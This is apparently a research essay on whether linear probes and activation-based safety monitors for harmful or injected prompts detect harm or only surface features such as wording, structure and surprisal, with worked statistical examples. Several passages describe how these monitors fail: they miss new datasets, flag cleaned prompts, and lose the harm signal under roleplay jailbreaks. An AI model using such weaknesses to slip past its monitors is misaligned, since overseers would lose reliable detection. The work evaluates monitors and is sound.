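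*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on trained networks with probes on networks whose weights have been randomly reset. In one experiment, the researchers passed vectors for place names through randomly initialised transformer blocks. A linear probe on the last block's output still explained about 38% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. A probe that beats random guessing may therefore be using only information that was already in the network's input.

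To test whether vocabulary explained the Olmo result, the forum researchers had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. Near initialisation, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but it rose again as training progressed. This suggests that shared vocabulary inflated the early scores and that later checkpoints had learned something that carries over to new wording.

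The prompts about violence and privacy kept a near-perfect AUROC at initialisation even after rewriting, so the rewriting must have left or introduced some surface difference. One possible source is the rewriting instructions, which required harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, to keep the typical length and punctuation of the training prompts.

The researchers also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and computed new directions. The average AUROC was 0.512, close to chance, but individual results varied much more at later checkpoints. In a trained network, a small accidental imbalance between two random groups can align with a strong existing difference between prompts. A high AUROC from a single direction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

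The same method gave a different result for truthfulness, where AUROC on a dataset of statements about cities started well below its maximum and rose during training. High scores at initialisation therefore depend on the prompts and do not automatically result from using difference in means.

### What probes for malicious input learn

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes trained to detect malicious prompts mostly learn instruction patterns and trigger words. They tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, training a linear classifier on the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

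Detection was much worse on new datasets. Probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails detected only 11% to 31% of HarmBench prompts and 12% to 43% of AdvBench prompts. When the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions instead, the probes detected 0% to 8% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 15% of AdvBench prompts. Probes were not reliably better on larger models. The BeaverTails-trained probe detected 42% of AdvBench prompts in Llama-3.1-8B but 17% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

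One reason may be the form of the training prompts. If the harmful examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe can learn to recognise questions. AdvBench's requests are instructions, so such a probe would tend to label them harmless.

Wang and colleagues next trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, and was usually above 95%. The wording alone was therefore enough to separate most of these datasets, although the activation probes may not have used the same wording.

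In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to change the sentence patterns. The table gives results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Harmful source | Accuracy, original test set | Cleaned prompts labelled harmless | Paraphrased prompts labelled harmless |
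|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes flagged most of the cleaned prompts as malicious, even though the prompts no longer contained harmful requests. After the prompts were paraphrased, the probes labelled most of them correctly. In a separate test, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The entropy trend that Nikolenko and colleagues measured also failed on hard benign prompts, which scored as more harmful than the harmful prompts in one dataset.

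Paraphrasing may have changed predictability as well as sentence structure. The cleaning instructions called for harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may therefore have read strangely until paraphrasing made them more natural. If the probes responded partly to surprising wording, that could also explain the pattern in the table. Comparing the perplexity of the original, cleaned and paraphrased prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

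As with Kirch and colleagues' probes, the low accuracy could also come from a misplaced threshold. If harmful prompts score 9, their cleaned versions score 6 and Alpaca instructions score 1, a threshold of 5 would wrongly flag every cleaned prompt as harmful, even though the probe ranks each harmful prompt above its cleaned version. Measuring AUROC between the original and cleaned prompts would show whether this happens.

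The Olmo researchers made this comparison with the same datasets. AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7 at initialisation and generally rose during training, so the trained model's activations helped distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with the same structure. When the researchers used the paraphrased versions as the harmless set, high scores reappeared early in training because the two sets again differed in sentence structure. The comparison with matched structure is therefore the better test, though a model could also do well on it by learning which individual words are dangerous.

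Two other results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the poor generalisation comes from how the probes were trained. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on the training datasets, but those trained on BeaverTails detected only 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts. Base models gave similar results to instruction-tuned ones, so refusal training had little effect on the probes' performance.

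When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, they classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. The models could therefore recognise harm in these prompts without training on the datasets' punctuation or phrasing. But these were the original prompts, which are easy to classify from their words, so the result doesn't show how well the models would classify the cleaned versions.

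### Probes that pass harder tests

Some probes do work well on new datasets. Llorente-Saguer's fitted directions separated harmful prompts in two new datasets from XSTest's hard benign prompts, with average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.979. These figures don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' low detection rates, because AUROC, unlike a detection rate, doesn't depend on a threshold.

However, the probe separated harmful prompts from XSTest's hard benign prompts slightly better than from ordinary Alpaca instructions. AUROC was higher with XSTest for all three harmful datasets. For HarmBench, it was 0.979 with XSTest and 0.961 with Alpaca. If dangerous-sounding words were the probe's main difficulty, XSTest would probably have lowered its score. XSTest's questions may have been easier because they differ in form from HarmBench's instructions.

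Tsatsos avoided this problem by comparing XSTest's own safe and unsafe prompts. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.508, and one that used word counts reached 0.679. His activation probes outperformed the best text classifier in all eight test splits for all four models, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC.

The same probes often flagged OR-Bench's harmless prompts as harmful on the base models, and their false alarm rate rose to between 38% and 68% on the reasoning models.

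A probe that passes one test for surface features may also still rely on another. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.7 percentage points. In most comparisons, the activation probes beat a classifier based on the input's word vectors by at least 10 points. But only 820 of the 4,000 prompts had a suitable rewrite, and in one setting a classifier based on prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.995. Synonyms barely change a prompt's length, so they wouldn't remove that signal.

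Better training examples can make a probe less dependent on such shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied instructions that an attacker inserts into text a model processes. A standard probe scored near 1.00 on the usual test but flagged a median of 80% of clean versions of the attacked conversations and 98% of harmless look-alikes. A new classifier trained with matched harmless examples flagged 17% of the clean versions and 11% of the look-alikes in the same applications, and still detected nearly all plain-text attacks. The same classifier trained on the standard data still flagged most of both, so the improvement came mainly from the examples.

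The standard probe flagged 80% of the clean versions, but its AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their clean versions was still 0.87. As in the threshold example, it ranked attacks above clean versions fairly well but had learned a poor boundary between them. Matched examples and the new classifier together raised the AUROC to 0.98.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) responds to Wang and colleagues with a different method, which adds a request to classify the prompt before the probe reads the activations. Probes trained this way transferred better to new datasets, even when the request used only the labels "A" and "B" and no attack-related words. Trigger words in the request therefore can't explain the gain. However, the added request is itself an instruction pattern, and the study doesn't claim that its probe detects true harmfulness.

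## How to control for token entropy, and when control misleads

Suppose a prompt's activation vector has a length of 100, plus 5 for every bit of average surprisal, plus random variation. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.) Harmfulness itself has no effect on length. If the harmful prompts in a dataset average 4 bits and the others average 3, their average lengths are 120 and 115. With a standard deviation of 5 within each class, Cohen's $d$ is 1 and AUROC is about 0.76. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a safety signal, but it disappears among prompts with equal surprisal.

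The adjustment removes the whole gap only if the researcher measures surprisal accurately. Suppose surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits within each class, and the researcher estimates it with a different model, which adds errors of the same size. Half of the measured variance within each class is then error, so the fitted slope falls from 5 to 2.5 per bit and an apparent harm effect of 2.5 remains. A gap that shrinks by half after adjustment may therefore still come entirely from predictability.

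Differences in surprisal can also hide a real effect. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested 28 hand-written attack methods and found that perplexity essentially worked in reverse as a detector, which it attributes to the attacks having low perplexity and the benign prompts having relatively high perplexity. If each bit of surprisal added 5 to vector length and harm also added 5, harmful prompts averaging 3 bits and harmless ones averaging 4 would show no raw gap. Adjusting for surprisal would reveal the effect of harm.

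### When entropy is a result of refusal

In the surprisal example, whoever assembled the prompts chose both their subjects and their wording. The wording determines surprisal, and surprisal affects vector length. Harm and length are therefore correlated even if the model has not detected any harm. Surprisal is a confounder, and holding it fixed removes the correlation it creates.

Harmful subjects may also require rarer words, in which case the subject causes part of the gap, but only through wording. Someone building a monitor might want to keep that part, while someone testing whether the model represents harm should remove it.

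Low entropy can also be a result of the refusal. When the model processes a harmful request and prepares a refusal, this changes the activation vector and makes the first word of the reply easy to predict.

Two findings make this path plausible. Shen and colleagues found that refusal wording such as "Sorry" had lower entropy than compliant wording such as "Sure" in the replies they measured, so adjusting for entropy during a reply is close to adjusting for whether the reply is a refusal. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that, in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B, the topic is largely determined before the first output token. For example, when the model was asked to think of a food, its choice varied much less across 50 samples than the base model's did.

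Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Just before it replies, its activation vector has length 110 if it will refuse and 100 if it will answer.

| Entropy of the first reply token | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Vector length, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats (refusal) | 90 | 10 | 110 |
| 1.2 nats (answer) | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The average vector length is 109 for harmful prompts and 101 for harmless ones. This gap of 8 is a real effect, since harm leads to refusal and refusal lengthens the vector. But the gap is zero within each row, so adjusting for entropy removes it. Entropy shows which prompts the model refused, so the adjustment holds the mediator, refusal, fixed. The adjusted result shows only that harm has no effect on length apart from refusal.

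In both examples, the gap disappears after adjustment. The researcher can't tell from the numbers alone whether the adjustment removed a confounder or erased a real effect. To find out, the researcher needs to either know which event came first or intervene in the model.

Controlling for entropy can even create a gap between harmful and harmless prompts where none exists. Suppose half the prompts in each class are easy, with a vector length of 90, and half are hard, with a length of 100, so both classes average 95. The model refuses every harmful prompt, so entropy is low for all of them. For harmless prompts, entropy is low only when the question is easy. Among low-entropy prompts, the harmful ones therefore average 95 and the harmless ones average 90. Statisticians call entropy a collider in this case, because refusal and ease both affect it.

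### Choosing what to measure

A researcher studying the vector at token $t$ can measure three related quantities.

| Quantity | What determines it | Use as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before the token, $H_t$ | The text before token $t$ | Usually suitable in the user's text |
| Surprisal of the token, $s_t$ | The earlier text and token $t$ | The main control in the user's text |
| Entropy after the token, $H_{t+1}$ | The vector at $t$, through later layers | Usually unsuitable, because it is a consequence of the vector |

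Adjusting for $H_{t+1}$ is especially problematic at the last layer, where entropy neurons change the vector's length and thereby the entropy. The adjustment would remove some of the variation in length that the researcher wants to explain.

The other two quantities aren't entirely safe to control for either. Once a chat model has processed the harmful part of a request, its predictions for the user's remaining words may reflect that harm. Surprisal from the base model is a useful check because that model has had no refusal training, but it is a less accurate measure of what surprised the chat model, so it may leave some confounding in place. Reporting the gap with each adjustment would show how much the result depends on the choice of control.

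The last token before the reply is usually a fixed template marker, so its surprisal barely varies between prompts, and the entropy of the next-token prediction there can reflect a refusal. A better control at this position is the average and maximum surprisal of the user's tokens. The maximum helps detect a single strange word.

Entropy within a reply also depends on whether the model wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text at about 70 billion parameters, but no lower at about 2 billion. When they started Llama's reply with a topic that conflicted with its own choice, entropy rose in the text that followed. Supplying the opening words to compare refusals with answers may therefore change entropy for reasons unrelated to harm.

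### Matching prompts and tokens

The simplest adjustment is to compare harmful and harmless prompts with similar surprisal. The researcher sorts the prompts into surprisal bins, discards some until each bin contains equal numbers from both classes, and compares the average lengths.

The bins need to be narrow. In the surprisal example, if both classes follow bell curves, harmful prompts in the bin from 3 to 4 bits still average about 0.12 bits more than harmless ones, which leaves a false gap in length of about 0.6.

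Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, used a more elaborate version of this method in a study unrelated to harm. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in stages on facts about people with invented names. A probe on the activations distinguished names learned early from names learned late with about 90% accuracy. At some positions, vectors for the later names tended to be longer, so the probe might have relied on length or the model's confidence.

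To test this, the researchers balanced the two groups on six statistics of the activation vector at once, including its length. In a separate test, they balanced seven statistics of the logits, including entropy. Exact balance can require discarding a lot of data, because six statistics with 15 bins each have more than 11 million possible combinations and there are only 12,800 training examples. A probe trained on less data may perform worse for that reason alone, so the researchers also trained probes on random subsets of the same size as the balanced set.

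Balancing the activation statistics reduced accuracy more than random discarding did at only about two of the last ten token positions. Balancing the logit statistics had a stronger effect at the same two positions. Length and next-token entropy therefore couldn't explain most of the probe's success. At one position where lengths did not differ between the groups, accuracy was still about 70%.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also generated 20 continuations from each position and measured how confident and varied they were. Balancing on these measures lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Next-token entropy can therefore miss uncertainty about the rest of a reply.

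Krasheninnikov and colleagues could balance on length because they wanted to know what else a probe could use. A study of harmful prompts that treats length as the outcome would need to drop this step, because balancing on length would force the gap to zero.

Researchers can also match individual tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared words in a category with random tokens of similar frequency, character length, vector norm and type (such as lowercase words or punctuation). It relaxed these criteria when no token met them all. For harmful prompts, the most direct comparison is between occurrences of the same token at similar positions and levels of surprisal, such as "kill" in a threat and in a question about a computer program.

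### Regression and overlap

Regression uses all the data instead of discarding examples that have no match. For token $t$ of prompt $i$, a suitable model is

$$\|h_{it}\| = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{harm}_i + \gamma\,s_{it} + \tau_{x_{it}} + \pi_t + \lambda L_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\mathrm{harm}_i$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for others, $L_i$ is the prompt's length in tokens, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Each distinct token $x$ has its own constant $\tau_x$, and each position has its own constant $\pi_t$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gap that remains after adjustment.

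Token identity belongs in the statistical model because Chang and colleagues found that an instruction's last token explained nearly all the variance in harm scores in most of their runs. Token position also matters. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measured how the residual streams of 16 models are organised and compared each model with a reference value. Only Gemma-3-12b scored above the reference, and its first-position vectors were 11 times the usual length. Controls that limited the first token's influence moved it below the reference, so the sign of the result had depended on that token's long vector.

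If the data come from several models, each model needs its own baseline. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used a separate baseline for each model when it tested whether probes worked only because their training and test sentences were similar. Probe accuracy varied with similarity in length, vocabulary and representation, but the probes still succeeded with the contribution of similarity removed.

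When harmful and harmless prompts have no surprisal values in common, the data can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of surprisal. Regression still produces an estimate, so the researcher should check for overlap first. Plain requests from AdvBench, for example, average below 6 nats per token, and most attacks with machine-optimised suffixes average far more. Suppose vector length rises by 5 per nat up to 6 nats and then stays level. A straight line fitted to the plain requests would overpredict length by 15 at 9 nats, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the attacks shorten vectors by 15.

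The refusal example has little overlap too. Its adjusted comparison depends on the 10 harmful prompts that the model answered and the 10 harmless ones it refused. These 20 prompts may be unusual in other ways, such as being ambiguous or containing a misleading word.

### Comparing nested models

Another way to express the adjustment is to measure how much better a regression predicts vector length when the harm label is added to the controls. The regressions with and without the label are nested, meaning that one contains all the predictors of the other. The table gives the share of variance in length that each set of predictors explains in the two worked examples, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

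| Predictors | Surprisal example | Refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm label | 20% | 64% |
| Surprisal or entropy | 71% | 100% |
| Both | 71% | 100% |

In each example, the harm label explains a fair amount by itself but adds nothing beyond what token entropy explains. Like the adjusted gaps, these figures don't show whether entropy is a confounder or a mediator.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used nested regressions to predict whole activation vectors. Its "encoding probe" starts with all the features, such as word meaning and grammar, then drops one group at a time and measures how much the unexplained variance rises. In BERT, a text model, removing grammatical features made the predictions worse even when word features remained, so the activations contained grammatical information that those word features did not capture.

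Their speech experiments show why this differs from an ordinary probe. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but speaker identity contributed less than speech sounds to predicting the activations. A harm probe with a high AUROC may likewise detect a difference that makes up very little of the activation vector.

*Beyond Decodability* warns that such comparisons are observational, and that a feature set's measured contribution depends partly on how many features it has and how detailed they are. Average surprisal per prompt is a much cruder control than surprisal for every token, and may leave more for the harm label to explain.

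### Dividing variance between activations and probabilities

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) divided variance this way to test whether a model's stated confidence merely reflects the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence by choosing one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

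The researchers predicted these ratings from the activations, from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and from both together. They tested each regression on questions that they had not used to fit it. The share that only the activations explain is

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max\left(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance explained, and "base" means the log-probabilities alone. To make the baseline strong, the researchers combined six summaries of the log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last answer tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break after the answer explained another 38%.

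The 38% figure is uncertain, since in another analysis activations at the same position explained about 75% of the variance by themselves. The difference may come from how strongly each regression penalised large weights, as the one that produced 38% used a fixed penalty. With either figure, the activations contain much more information about stated confidence than the log-probabilities do.

The baseline also contains only log-probabilities, which are negative surprisals. Entropy can differ between tokens with the same surprisal, so some of the 38% could reflect entropy.

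Kumaran and colleagues could also read confidence from positions where changing the activations didn't affect the confidence rating, so explained variance doesn't show that the model uses the information. They therefore swapped activations between questions, matching the questions and answers by length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one. To control for general disruption, they also swapped activations between two high-confidence answers.

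Their steering experiment is another reason to consider confidence when studying vector length. At layer 25, pushing activations strongly toward high or low confidence changed the vector's length by about 9% to 10%, in opposite directions. At the next token, these directions reversed. The steering was artificial, but it suggests that a difference in confidence could produce a length gap of a tenth, whose direction depends on the token.

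A researcher could apply the method to harmful prompts by predicting the harm label from surprisal, then adding vector length as a predictor and checking whether the prediction improves on new prompts. Adding the whole activation vector instead would not show whether length helps, because an improvement could come entirely from the vector's direction.

### Why thousands of tokens may be worth only hundreds

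Tokens from the same prompt share a subject, a writer and a format, so their vector lengths tend to be similar. Treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. For $n$ prompts of $m$ tokens each, with a correlation of $\rho$ between tokens in the same prompt, the effective number of independent tokens is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 prompts of 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 5,000 tokens are worth about 463 independent ones. The true standard error of the average is about 3.3 times the one calculated by treating all 5,000 tokens as independent. A gap that appears to be four standard errors from zero is therefore about 1.2 away, which could easily be chance.

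Longer prompts barely help. With 500 tokens each, the same 100 prompts would be worth about 496 independent tokens, and they could never be worth more than 500, however long they were. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the number of independent tokens they are worth.

The bootstrap can account for this correlation. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the tokens of each prompt drawn. They then repeat the whole analysis, including any matching, and record the adjusted gap. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an approximate uncertainty range. If the dataset contains matched pairs, or several jailbreak versions of one request, the researcher should draw each pair or set of versions as a unit.

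A permutation test instead asks how often shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. The shuffling should also move whole prompts, and do so within surprisal bins to preserve the difference in predictability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{shuffles with a gap at least as large})}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles. *Learning to Read Out* used 20 shuffles within bins, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 shuffles, the smallest is 0.001, which leaves more room to correct for testing many layers.

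### Random networks and base models

A network with random weights can show how much of a gap comes from the tokens themselves. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained and randomised Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Both kinds of model often got similar results on common scores for how well the dictionary entries could be explained in words. The entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

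The method of randomising weights matters when comparing the size of activations. Pythia's original starting weights can differ greatly in scale from its trained weights, which could change the length of the activation vectors. Heap and colleagues also tested networks with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. These networks resembled the trained models more closely than those with the original starting weights did, so they are a better comparison for vector length.

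If a network with random weights also has longer activation vectors on harmful prompts, token choice or prompt length is enough to produce a gap. If the gap disappears, the text's predictability could still be the cause in the trained model. A random network can't predict text, so randomising the weights removes any effect of surprisal along with any recognition of harm.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other null models, including partly trained checkpoints and random rotations of the activations. Rotations can't test a gap in activation size because they preserve every vector's length and so would reproduce the gap exactly.

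A base model is a better control for predictability, since it predicts text well but has had no refusal training. If the gap in vector length is 10% in the chat model and 8% in its base model, most of it doesn't depend on safety training. Percentages are useful here because tuning can change all vector lengths together.

Each model still needs its own surprisal values. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's base version had nearly the same entropy on the chat model's text as on other models' text, and that chat formatting had only a modest effect. In OLMo-3 32B, lower entropy on the model's own text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. Later training stages extended it to other formats. Checkpoints from these stages could show whether a length gap appears at the same stage as a change in entropy.

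### Separating harm from refusal in the choice of prompts

Hard benign prompts test whether a gap between harmful and benign prompts comes from alarming subjects or wording, but their labels also need checking. JailbreakBench labels a request for an email asking for login details as benign, but Nikolenko and colleagues list the behaviour as phishing. If a model treats such a prompt as harmful, a small gap may reflect a questionable label rather than a failure to distinguish harm.

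Comparing harmful with harmless requests only among those the model answers, or only among those it refuses, removes the difference in refusal. But selecting by refusal can bias the comparison, as in the collider example, because the harmless requests that a model refuses are probably atypical.

Comparing refused and answered versions of the same request keeps the subject fixed. The versions must differ in wording, because an identical prompt produces the same activations whether the model goes on to refuse or answer. Since the wording differs, surprisal still needs to be matched, and the researcher should compare the versions at the same template token.

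*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how to track both stages. It pairs harmful and benign requests and measures the difference between their average activations twice, first over the request's tokens and then over the template tokens that introduce the reply. If roleplay leaves the difference strong at the request but weakens it at the template tokens, the model may still represent the request as harmful without using that information to refuse. Measuring activation length over the same two sets of tokens would show whether a gap in length appears at the request or only at the template tokens.

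### The missing test of activation size

No published study appears to report the difference in activation size between harmful and harmless prompts both before and after adjusting for entropy or surprisal. Zhang and colleagues measured correlations between vector length and output entropy in late layers, which allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference entropy could explain. With a correlation of 0.63, a difference of half a standard deviation in entropy would go with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in length. To account for a Cohen's $d$ of 0.5 in length, the entropy difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations. However, this estimate may not apply to user prompts.

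The closest design, from *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence* (Abreu Filho, 2026), has no experimental results yet. The paper suggests that robust safety training should make a model do more internal work on harmful requests while keeping its output entropy low. It calls this extra work "friction" and lists activation norms, processing time and the amount of computation as ways to measure it. The design treats entropy as a second outcome instead of adjusting for it, which avoids erasing an effect that works through refusal.

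Abreu Filho proposes pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length, technical vocabulary and style, and recording the ratio of their perplexities. He doesn't require a ratio of 1, since real harmful requests may use rarer language. But even a modest difference can matter. In the surprisal example, a ratio of 1.2 means a difference of 0.26 bits, which would lengthen the harmful prompt's vector by about 1.3.

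The proposal defines friction as the change in a measurement when the researcher removes a direction associated with safety from the model's activations. This definition could produce a positive result automatically, because removing any component shortens a vector, and removing a larger component shortens it more. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt both have vectors of length 100, with components of 30 and 10 along the safety direction. Removing those components shortens the vectors by 4.6 and 0.5, so the harmful prompt would appear to cause more friction even though the original lengths were equal. Comparing the unaltered lengths avoids this problem.

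With the unaltered lengths, the same pairs could provide the missing test. For each pair $i$, the researcher would fit

$$\|h_{i,\text{harmful}}\| - \|h_{i,\text{harmless}}\| = a + b \log_2 R_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $R_i$ is the harmful prompt's perplexity divided by the harmless one's. The average of the left-hand side is the gap before adjustment, and $a$ is the gap at equal perplexity. In the surprisal example, the average difference of 1 bit corresponds to a ratio of 2, so the raw gap is 5, $b$ is 5 and $a$ is 0. The ratios must vary between pairs, preferably on both sides of 1. If every harmful prompt had exactly twice the perplexity of its partner, the regression couldn't separate $a$ from $b$.
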